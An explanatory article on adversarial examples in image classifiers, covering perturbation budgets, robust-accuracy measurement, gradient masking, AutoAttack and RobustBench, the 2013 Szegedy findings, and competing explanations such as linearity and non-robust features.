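# Adversarial examples in deep networks and the finding that larger networks are more robust

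## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs. *Lecture 11* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), part of the notes for a deep-learning course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows a picture of a pig that a network labels an airliner after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such inputs in deep neural networks in 2013, and research on defences then found that larger networks resist attack better. That can mean that size helps a network whose training included attacks, or that size helps by itself, and the two claims need separate evidence. Both depend on measurements of robustness, which have often been badly wrong.

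Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spammers who got past email filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and modelled this as a game between classifier and adversary. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used gradients, as most later attacks do, to get malicious PDF files past support vector machines (an earlier kind of classifier) and small neural networks.

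### Classifiers, gradients and network size

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel in a greyscale picture and three (red, green and blue) in a colour one. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1.

A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. In the simple form given in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives a score, or logit, for every label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the label with the highest probability is the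 network's answer.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and their number is its size, which the early papers call capacity. A designer can increase it by making layers wider (more units in each) or by adding layers, which makes the network deeper. Widening adds parameters faster. Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of weights between them, while doubling the number of equal layers only about doubles the total. Many image networks have names that give their depth and width. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design, and about 36 million parameters; WideResNet-70-16 has about 267 million. A network is overparametrized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. Both of these networks are heavily overparametrized for a dataset of 50,000 small images.

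The loss measures how wrong the network is during training. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and training changes the parameters in many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

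An attacker can use the same calculus on the image. With the parameters fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for every pixel value, and the sign of that entry gives the direction in which a small nudge makes the loss rise. Mądry and colleagues set the two problems side by side, with x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the parameters, δ for the change and Δ for the set of changes the attacker may make:

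$$\text{training: } \min_{\theta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attempts the second problem in a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) in many small ones.

### The formal definition and the budget

Take an image x that the classifier labels correctly as c. In the definition of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, a second image z is an adversarial example for x when

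$$\arg\max_{k}\, g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \leq \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d,$$

where g_k is the classifier's score for label k and d in the exponent is the number of pixel values. In words, the classifier gets z wrong, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a legal image with every value between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Any wrong label will do here, which makes the attack untargeted; in a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance.

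Two ways of measuring the distance dominate the literature. For a change δ with entries δ₁, δ₂ and so on,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so limiting it doesn't limit how many values change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so under a fixed limit, a large change to one pixel value leaves less room to change the others.

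The most common budget for small colour images is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It lets the attacker change every colour value in every pixel at once, each by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, or about 3% of the range. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 200 and blue at 64, the attacker can set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 192 to 208 and blue from 56 to 72. That gives 17 levels for each colour and 4,913 possible colours for the pixel, all close to the original. Values cannot leave the scale, so a blue of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0.

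Budgets in different norms can't be compared by their numerical size alone. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, and the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. Yet an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image moves each value by only 2.3 levels, while changing every value by the full eight levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. But an attacker who uses the whole ℓ2 budget on a single value can move it by 127 levels, far more than the eight allowed under the ℓ∞ budget.

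Researchers choose the budgets so that a person would still give the altered image its original label. The norms only roughly approximate human perception, however, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees preserves its content but changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a network could resist every change within the budget and still misclassify a slightly rotated image. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore describe robustness within a budget as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. They add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

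### The datasets

Most of the evidence on image classifiers comes from three collections of labelled images. The last column gives the budgets that Croce and Hein used for most of their ℓ∞ tests.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Values per image | Training images | Held-out images | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28×28, greyscale | 784 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.3 |
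| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | Varies; usually cropped to 224×224, colour | 150,528 | About 1.28 million | 50,000 | 4/255 |

The MNIST budget is large, about 76 levels out of 255. A person can easily see the change, but the digits stay legible because they are nearly white strokes on black. CIFAR-100, also common, has the same number of images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, but has 100 classes.

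### Robust accuracy and what the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. An image that the network misclassifies before the attack counts as a failure in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and in practice it is much lower. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean clean accuracy of 87.5% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.4% for 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255.

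Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this information but can send the network many inputs and study its outputs, or train a substitute network and attack that instead. The second method relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. Biggio and colleagues had already tested both kinds of attacker on their malware detectors, under the names "perfect" and "limited" knowledge.

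Serious claims of robustness usually concern the white-box case. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and more, and a defence that fails once its details leak gives little assurance.

### Why the measured figure is only an upper bound

True robust accuracy depends on every possible change within the budget. At 8/255, one CIFAR-10 image can have up to 17 to the power 3,072 altered versions, a number with about 3,780 digits, even counting only whole-number levels. Nobody can check them all, and there is probably no efficient method that works in general, because the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*.

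Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images that the network still classifies correctly. Each success produces an adversarial example that can be checked, but a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining images. The measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true value, and usually higher. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving, for some images, that no change within the budget can make the network misclassify them. Croce and colleagues left this bound out of their benchmark because it is often far below the true value.

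Measured robustness can far exceed true robustness. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks, which measured the change to an image by its ℓ2 norm, its ℓ∞ norm and the number of altered pixels, and found adversarial examples for 100% of images on distilled networks.

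### Gradient masking

Gradient masking often causes failures of this kind. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, so a network can appear robust because its gradients have become useless to the attack, even though the adversarial examples remain. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network processes the image. A tiny change to the input then usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack stalls at its starting point. A change large enough to cross a rounding threshold may still fool the network.

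Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, staying within the budget specified in each defence's paper.

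They used a different method for each cause. Where a defence contained a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, they ran the image forward through the real defence but computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of that step. Often the approximation was "output equals input", which works because a step meant to clean up an image returns nearly the same image. Where a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a long chain of computation made gradients vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in terms of a different variable. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six broken defences, leaving aside any adversarial training combined with them. The partially broken defence, tested on MNIST, kept 55%.

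Both defences that did not mask gradients were forms of adversarial training, in which a network is trained on new adversarial examples generated against it as it changes. The version from Aleksander Madry's group kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated its claims.

Their paper also lists symptoms of masking that any tester can check for:

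- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack success rate.
- An unlimited budget does not bring the attack success rate to 100%, although an attacker free to change everything could simply substitute a picture of something else.

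### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They wanted a test that needed no tuning. They showed that part of the problem was the way people commonly ran PGD, with a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

Attacks that use the cross-entropy loss can make a network look more robust than it is, because the loss depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but its probability for the chosen label rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. This can happen without anyone intending it. One CIFAR-10 network tested had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. An attack using cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, while the full set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. The replacement loss divides the gap between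 the correct label's logit and the largest logit among the other labels by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so scaling all the logits equally doesn't change the loss.

AutoAttack is the resulting set of four attacks, with the same settings for every network:

- **APGD with cross-entropy.** A version of PGD that runs for 100 steps, halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
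- **Targeted APGD with the new loss.** The same procedure, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- **Targeted FAB.** A white-box attack that seeks the smallest change that alters the label, again for nine target labels.
- **Square Attack.** A black-box attack that uses random search and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Using several kinds of attack matters because some networks defeat one of them almost entirely. Random search doesn't use gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

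Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which came from an attack that required far more computation.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grew out of this work, ranks networks by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed budgets: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for the CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Bunzel counted 186 defended networks across four of its lists. To keep out defences that merely obstruct attacks, the organisers admit only networks that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. They also invite adaptive attacks, each designed against one particular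 defence, and publish the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network.

That invitation is needed because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues then reached 7.4% by restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once. This black-box attack had been more effective than the white-box ones on that network, a classic symptom of masking, and AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever this happens by more than 0.2 points. The bound looks much tighter for adversarially trained networks. The top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% when its developers added a further attack.

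Testing with a fixed set of attacks at a fixed budget has limits. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, assembled other sets of attacks and scored them over the whole range of budgets. In the ℓ∞ norm, these sets matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 held-out defences. The rankings of defences also depended heavily on ε. Moving away from the leaderboard's ℓ2 budget shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places, and in ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Strictly, a claim that one network is more robust than another, such as a larger one than a smaller one, holds only at the budget tested.

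## What did Szegedy and colleagues find in 2013?

In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported two surprising findings about deep networks. First, individual units in the higher layers carried no more meaning than random mixtures of units. Second, a barely visible change to an image could make a network mislabel it, and an optimization method could reliably find such changes. These altered images, called adversarial examples, made the paper famous. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which published the paper, later named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences (ICLR, 2024).

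### The expectation

Researchers valued deep networks for generalizing far from their training data. For example, a good network gives the same label to two photographs of a car taken from different angles, even though almost every pixel value differs. Researchers took for granted the easier case, that a network that labels a photograph correctly would also correctly label any image within some small distance of it. Many older techniques, such as kernel methods (which classify an input by its similarity to training examples), rest on the same smoothness assumption. The assumption seemed safe for vision because a tiny change to a picture almost never changes what it shows.

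High test accuracy was weaker confirmation than it looked, because it is an average over naturally occurring images, and wrong answers that such images almost never trigger barely affect it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a similar point in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014): the training images have big gaps around them, and training for accuracy on images of that kind does not reward continuity inside the gaps.

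### The L-BFGS attack

The attack is targeted. For an image x with d pixel values, a classifier f and a target label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that produces l:

$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\qquad x+r\in[0,1]^d.$$

There is no perturbation budget here: the attacker fixes the label and looks for the shortest distance.

The condition on the label makes the problem hard to solve directly, because a label either matches or doesn't and so provides no gradient to follow. The researchers replaced it with a penalty based on the network's loss for the label l:

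$$\min_{r}\ c\,\|r\|_2 + \text{loss}(x+r,\,l) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^d.$$

The loss falls as the network becomes more confident in l, and c sets how much weight the size of the change gets. If c is close to zero, the size of the change hardly matters, and the solution is an image that the network confidently labels l but that may look quite different from x. If c is very large, the solution is to change nothing, and the original label stays. Among the solutions that get the label l, the one with the largest c has the smallest change. (The paper calls for the minimum c, which must be a slip, since c multiplies the size of the change.) Carlini and Wagner suggest finding this c by bisection, which means solving the problem for one value of c, raising c if the result has the label l, lowering it if not, and repeating.

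For each value of c, Szegedy and colleagues ran box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a standard optimization method. It follows the gradient but also estimates how the gradient changes from place to place, which lets it choose better steps. Storing that information in full for a 224×224 colour image would take a matrix of about 23 billion entries, so L-BFGS estimates it from its last few steps. The box constraint keeps each pixel value within its permitted range.

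This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). A network's loss generally isn't, so the search can settle on a larger change than necessary, and every distance it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. Carlini and Wagner's later attacks needed less total distortion than earlier ones in every comparison they made on undefended networks. These attacks could fool one ImageNet network, Inception v3, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value. L-BFGS was also slow, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) says this made training on its output impractical at the time.

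### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues attacked three kinds of network: small classifiers of MNIST digits; AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012; and a network of about a billion parameters trained on some 10 million unlabeled YouTube images, to which they added a car detector. On all of these networks, they found an adversarial example close to every image they tried.

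Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is the ℓ2 norm of r divided by the square root of d. For AlexNet, it averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 levels on the 0–255 scale. The researchers randomly chose which images to print, and the originals and altered versions look alike. AlexNet classified every altered image in that sample as an ostrich.

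Ordinary networks are still about this easy to fool. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) looked for the distortion sufficient to fool a network on 90% of the images it classifies correctly. The typical root-mean-square change was between 0.001 and 0.01, a range that includes AlexNet's figure. For one classifier, built on OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP, a change of only about 0.0004 was enough on 400×400 photographs of vegetable seeds. That is a tenth of a brightness level, and saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase most of it. The comparison with AlexNet is rough, since the images differ and any wrong label counted as a success in this attack.

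The MNIST experiments covered six classifiers. Three were linear, with no hidden layers, and differed only in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. Two others had two hidden layers each. The sixth was an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input, with a linear classifier on top. The final column gives the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. The parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes and exclude the autoencoder's reconstruction half.

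| Classifier | Parameters (approx.) | Test error, unaltered digits | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7,900 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 7,900 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 7,900 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 90,000 | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 199,000 | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 features | 318,000 | 1.9% | 0.086 |

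These distortions are roughly ten times as large as AlexNet's, and a person can see them but still read the digits easily. Heavy weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed to fool a linear classifier, but the classifier then got a fifth of the unaltered test digits wrong.

Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. The researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white. A person can barely read the resulting digits, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. It got none of the adversarial digits right, even though their distortion was only about 0.06, so the pattern of the change evidently matters much more than its size.

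### Transfer

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples are specific to one network's parameters. They measured how often examples made for one network also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data.

They began by feeding each MNIST classifier the examples built for the other five. The network with 100-unit layers misclassified 20.3% of the examples built for the one with 200-unit layers, which in turn misclassified 6.6% of the examples built for the 100-unit network. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, larger than either set of changes, caused no errors in either network. Some of the higher error rates overstate the effect of the altered examples. The linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay misclassified 21% to 35% of the other classifiers' examples, but it already misclassified 21% of the unaltered training digits.

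All six classifiers had learned from the same images, so the researchers then split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. The table gives the error rates on altered test digits.

| Altered digits | Network A | Network B (same half, other architecture) | Network C (other half, same architecture) |
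|---|---|---|---|
| Built for A, minimum distortion (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Built for A, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At minimum distortion the effect on C is real but small, since C got about 2% of the unaltered digits wrong anyway. The 26.2% is the highest transfer rate at minimum distortion, and the other five pairings of the three networks ranged from 5.1% to 8.2%. Low rates make sense because the attack stops as soon as the label changes. The image is then only just across A's decision boundary (the surface where A's answer switches from one label to another), so a network with a slightly different boundary may still get it right.

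Amplifying the same change moves the image further across the decision boundary. Transfer rates then ranged from 22% to 98% across the six pairings, while noise of equal size left the error rate below 3%. Networks with no training images in common therefore shared some weaknesses, which makes it hard to explain adversarial examples as overfitting to particular training images.

### Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet

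The researchers also looked for the instability in AlexNet's weights. They used the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. If one layer has constant L₁ and the next has L₂, a change of length 1 can grow to at most L₁ after the first layer and L₁ × L₂ after both. The product of all the layers' constants is therefore an upper bound on the constant of the whole network.

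Each layer's bound comes from its weight matrix W. A typical layer computes max(0, Wx + b). The bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, and replacing negative numbers with zero never pushes two outputs further apart. The most the layer can stretch a difference is therefore the most that W can stretch any vector, which is its largest singular value. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, stretch nothing. For AlexNet's five convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) and three fully connected ones, the bounds multiply to

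$$2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \times 3.12 \times 4 \times 4 \approx 7.9\times 10^{5}.$$

The product omits AlexNet's normalization layers, for which the paper gives a formula but no figure.

A small bound L would rule out short adversarial changes. Suppose the correct label's logit exceeds the next highest by m. A change r moves the logit vector by at most L‖r‖, which can narrow that gap by at most √2 L‖r‖, so no change shorter than m/(√2 L) can alter the label. With a gap of 10 and L = 1, a change would need an ℓ2 length of at least about 7.1 to alter the label. AlexNet's adversarial changes had a length of about 2.5, so they would have failed. With L = 7.9 × 10⁵, the guarantee covers only changes shorter than about 0.000009, less than a four-hundredth of the change needed to move one pixel value by one level.

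A large bound, however, proves nothing, as Szegedy and colleagues stressed. The bound is reached only if the direction each layer stretches most is the direction in which the previous layer's output has changed most, and this need not happen. Suppose one layer stretches horizontal differences tenfold and shrinks vertical ones to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. The bound is 10 × 10 = 100, yet the two layers together leave every difference unchanged. Shalizi also objected that a Lipschitz constant is a global property. The largest stretch anywhere in image space may occur far from any photograph, while adversarial examples concern what happens close to one. The bounds also don't explain transfer. Szegedy and colleagues did suggest penalizing the bounds during training, in the hope of better generalization.

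### The "pockets" conjecture

To explain how a network can do well on test images yet misclassify slightly altered copies of them, Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability, so a test set almost never contains one, but that the pockets are dense, like the rational numbers, so there is one close to virtually every image. They added that they didn't know how common such inputs are.

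Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made the analogy concrete. Their classifier sorts real numbers into positive and negative but deliberately misclassifies every rational number. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier's accuracy is perfect, yet every input has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. They pointed out that nobody had explained how training would produce such a strange rule.

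The analogy can't literally hold for a neural network. Logits vary continuously with the image, so a label that leads by some margin at one image also leads throughout a small ball around it. Each correctly labelled image is therefore surrounded by a region, however tiny, of other correctly labelled images, and the same is true of misclassified ones. Experiments can still measure how large and how connected the misclassified regions are.

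The pockets of adversarial examples appear to be large. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which two of the original authors co-wrote a year later, rejected the idea of fine pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit along a single adversarial direction and found that the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of distances. They also argued that separately trained networks share errors, which would be unlikely if the errors occurred only at very precise locations. Gu and Rigazio's 2014 measurements also found the pockets relatively large and locally continuous, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020).

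The most direct evidence comes from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest change that alters the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for dozens of directions. They also tested random mixtures of these directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and on an ordinarily trained network the changes became noticeable only after about the fiftieth direction. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, the network would still have labelled most of the mixtures correctly at such distances. The measurements cover a small part of a 3,072-dimensional space, and many of the mixtures left the valid pixel range before reaching a boundary, but Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict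 the conjecture.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, go further and question whether such inputs are rare. They started from random noise and altered it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. They interpret this to mean that each class fills image space, but the measure counts directions of variation, not volume, so it doesn't prove that. The more modest part of the conjecture survives: natural images are seldom adversarial examples and small random changes seldom produce them, though the cause is still disputed.

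### Network size

Szegedy and colleagues made no claim about network size, and their MNIST table doesn't establish that size matters. Among the three classifiers with hidden units, the minimum distortion does rise with the number of parameters, from 0.058 to 0.065 to 0.086. But these classifiers differ in more than size, because the autoencoder learned its features differently from the two-layer networks. The largest distortion in the table, 0.14, belongs to a linear classifier with only about 7,900 parameters. Weight decay alone explains why its distortion is larger than those of the other two linear classifiers.

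The split-data experiment gives the opposite ordering. Network B, with about 158,000 parameters, had a minimum distortion of 0.059, and network A, with about 90,000, had 0.062. Networks A and C were the same size but differed by 0.004, more than half the gap between the 100-unit and 200-unit networks in the table. With one trained network per row, nobody can separate an effect of size from this kind of variation. All six classifiers in the table also received only ordinary training, so even a clear trend would not show whether size helps a network trained against attacks.

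## Why can such small changes fool a network?

Researchers first blamed adversarial examples on the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. A year after the discovery, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks were too linear. Others have since proposed explanations based on patterns in the training data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and how networks store information. No explanation is generally accepted, and several may be true at once, because an attacker needs only one weakness.

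### Linearity and many small changes

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. For a weight vector w and an image x, that sum is w·x, and if an attacker adds a change η, it becomes

$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta.$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can move each pixel value by at most ε. The sum rises most if the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, which means η = ε sign(w). Each pixel value then contributes ε times the size of its weight. With n pixel values and weights of average size m,

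$$w\cdot\eta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

The budget stays the same as n grows, but the effect grows in proportion to n.

An MNIST digit has n = 784 pixels. If m = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the sum shifts by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6, which is enough to take a two-class logistic classifier from 99.99% confidence in one label to 99.99% confidence in the other. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is εm√n (taking all the weights to be of size m), or about 0.7. The aligned change therefore shifts the sum √n times as far as the random one, which is 28 times as far for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224×224 colour photograph. This explains why random noise did so little damage in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

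Goodfellow and colleagues tried the sign change on a logistic classifier that told 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because they are easy to train. The fast gradient sign method therefore treats the loss as linear around each image. At the same ε, it made a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

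A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs near learned centres. One such network got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. RBF networks generalize poorly, though, and the researchers had trouble training deeper ones.

The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. A change raises the loss whenever it points roughly along the gradient and is large enough, so its exact position hardly matters. If networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, one change will point roughly along the gradients of all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving adversarial examples made for a maxout network to a linear softmax classifier and the RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both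 wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with only 54.3% for the RBF and maxout networks.

High dimension and linearity do not by themselves make a classifier fragile, though. The shift of 19.6 matters only relative to w·x, which is also a sum of n terms and may also grow with n. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a dataset in which every image has 3,072 values, all close to −1 (black) or all close to +1 (white). A linear classifier that adds them up gets a total near −3,072 or +3,072, while an attacker can move the total by only 3,072ε, so the classifier withstands any budget up to about 0.9. Linear classifiers are fragile when the evidence for the label is weak compared with the shift an attacker can cause. Tanay and Griffin also considered linearity an insufficient explanation. They attributed adversarial examples to decision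 boundaries that tilt along directions in which real images barely vary, until they lie close to the data.

PGD, a many-step attack, improves on a single sign step. If the loss were linear throughout the allowed region, the single step would already be the best possible attack, so Salvatore and colleagues take PGD's improvement as a sign that local non-linearity matters too.

### Predictive features that people do not use

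Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. Training rewards a classifier for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change in the allowed set Δ:

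$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ \geq\ \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \geq\ \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the correct label on ordinary images but not on images that an attacker has changed slightly. Suppose, for example, that a faint texture has an average strength of 0.51 in cat photographs and 0.49 in dog photographs, and varies by only about 0.002 within each class. The texture identifies the animal almost perfectly. But an attacker can turn the cat's value into the dog's by shifting it by 0.02, and a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of about 0.031.

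Their main experiment tested whether such features exist in real datasets. They gave every training image a new label, then altered the image slightly, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so that an ordinarily trained network classified it under that label. To a person, the whole new training set looks mislabelled. For example, a photograph that still plainly shows a dog might be labelled a cat. They then trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

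If adversarial changes were only quirks of the first network, the second network should have learned nothing useful for classifying real photographs. The table gives the second network's accuracy on unaltered photographs. Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
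| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the harder test because every dog in the training set, for example, is labeled a cat. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call the dogs in the test set cats and get almost everything wrong. The network scored 43.7%, so it relied heavily on the invisible changes, and those changes carry real information about cats.

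Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, trying to filter out the fragile features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it in nearly the same way as to the training image. Ordinary training on these filtered images gave a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the normal test set. When they used an ordinary network as the filter, the newly trained network had almost no robustness.

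On this view, adversarial examples transfer from one network to another because networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. The researchers trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

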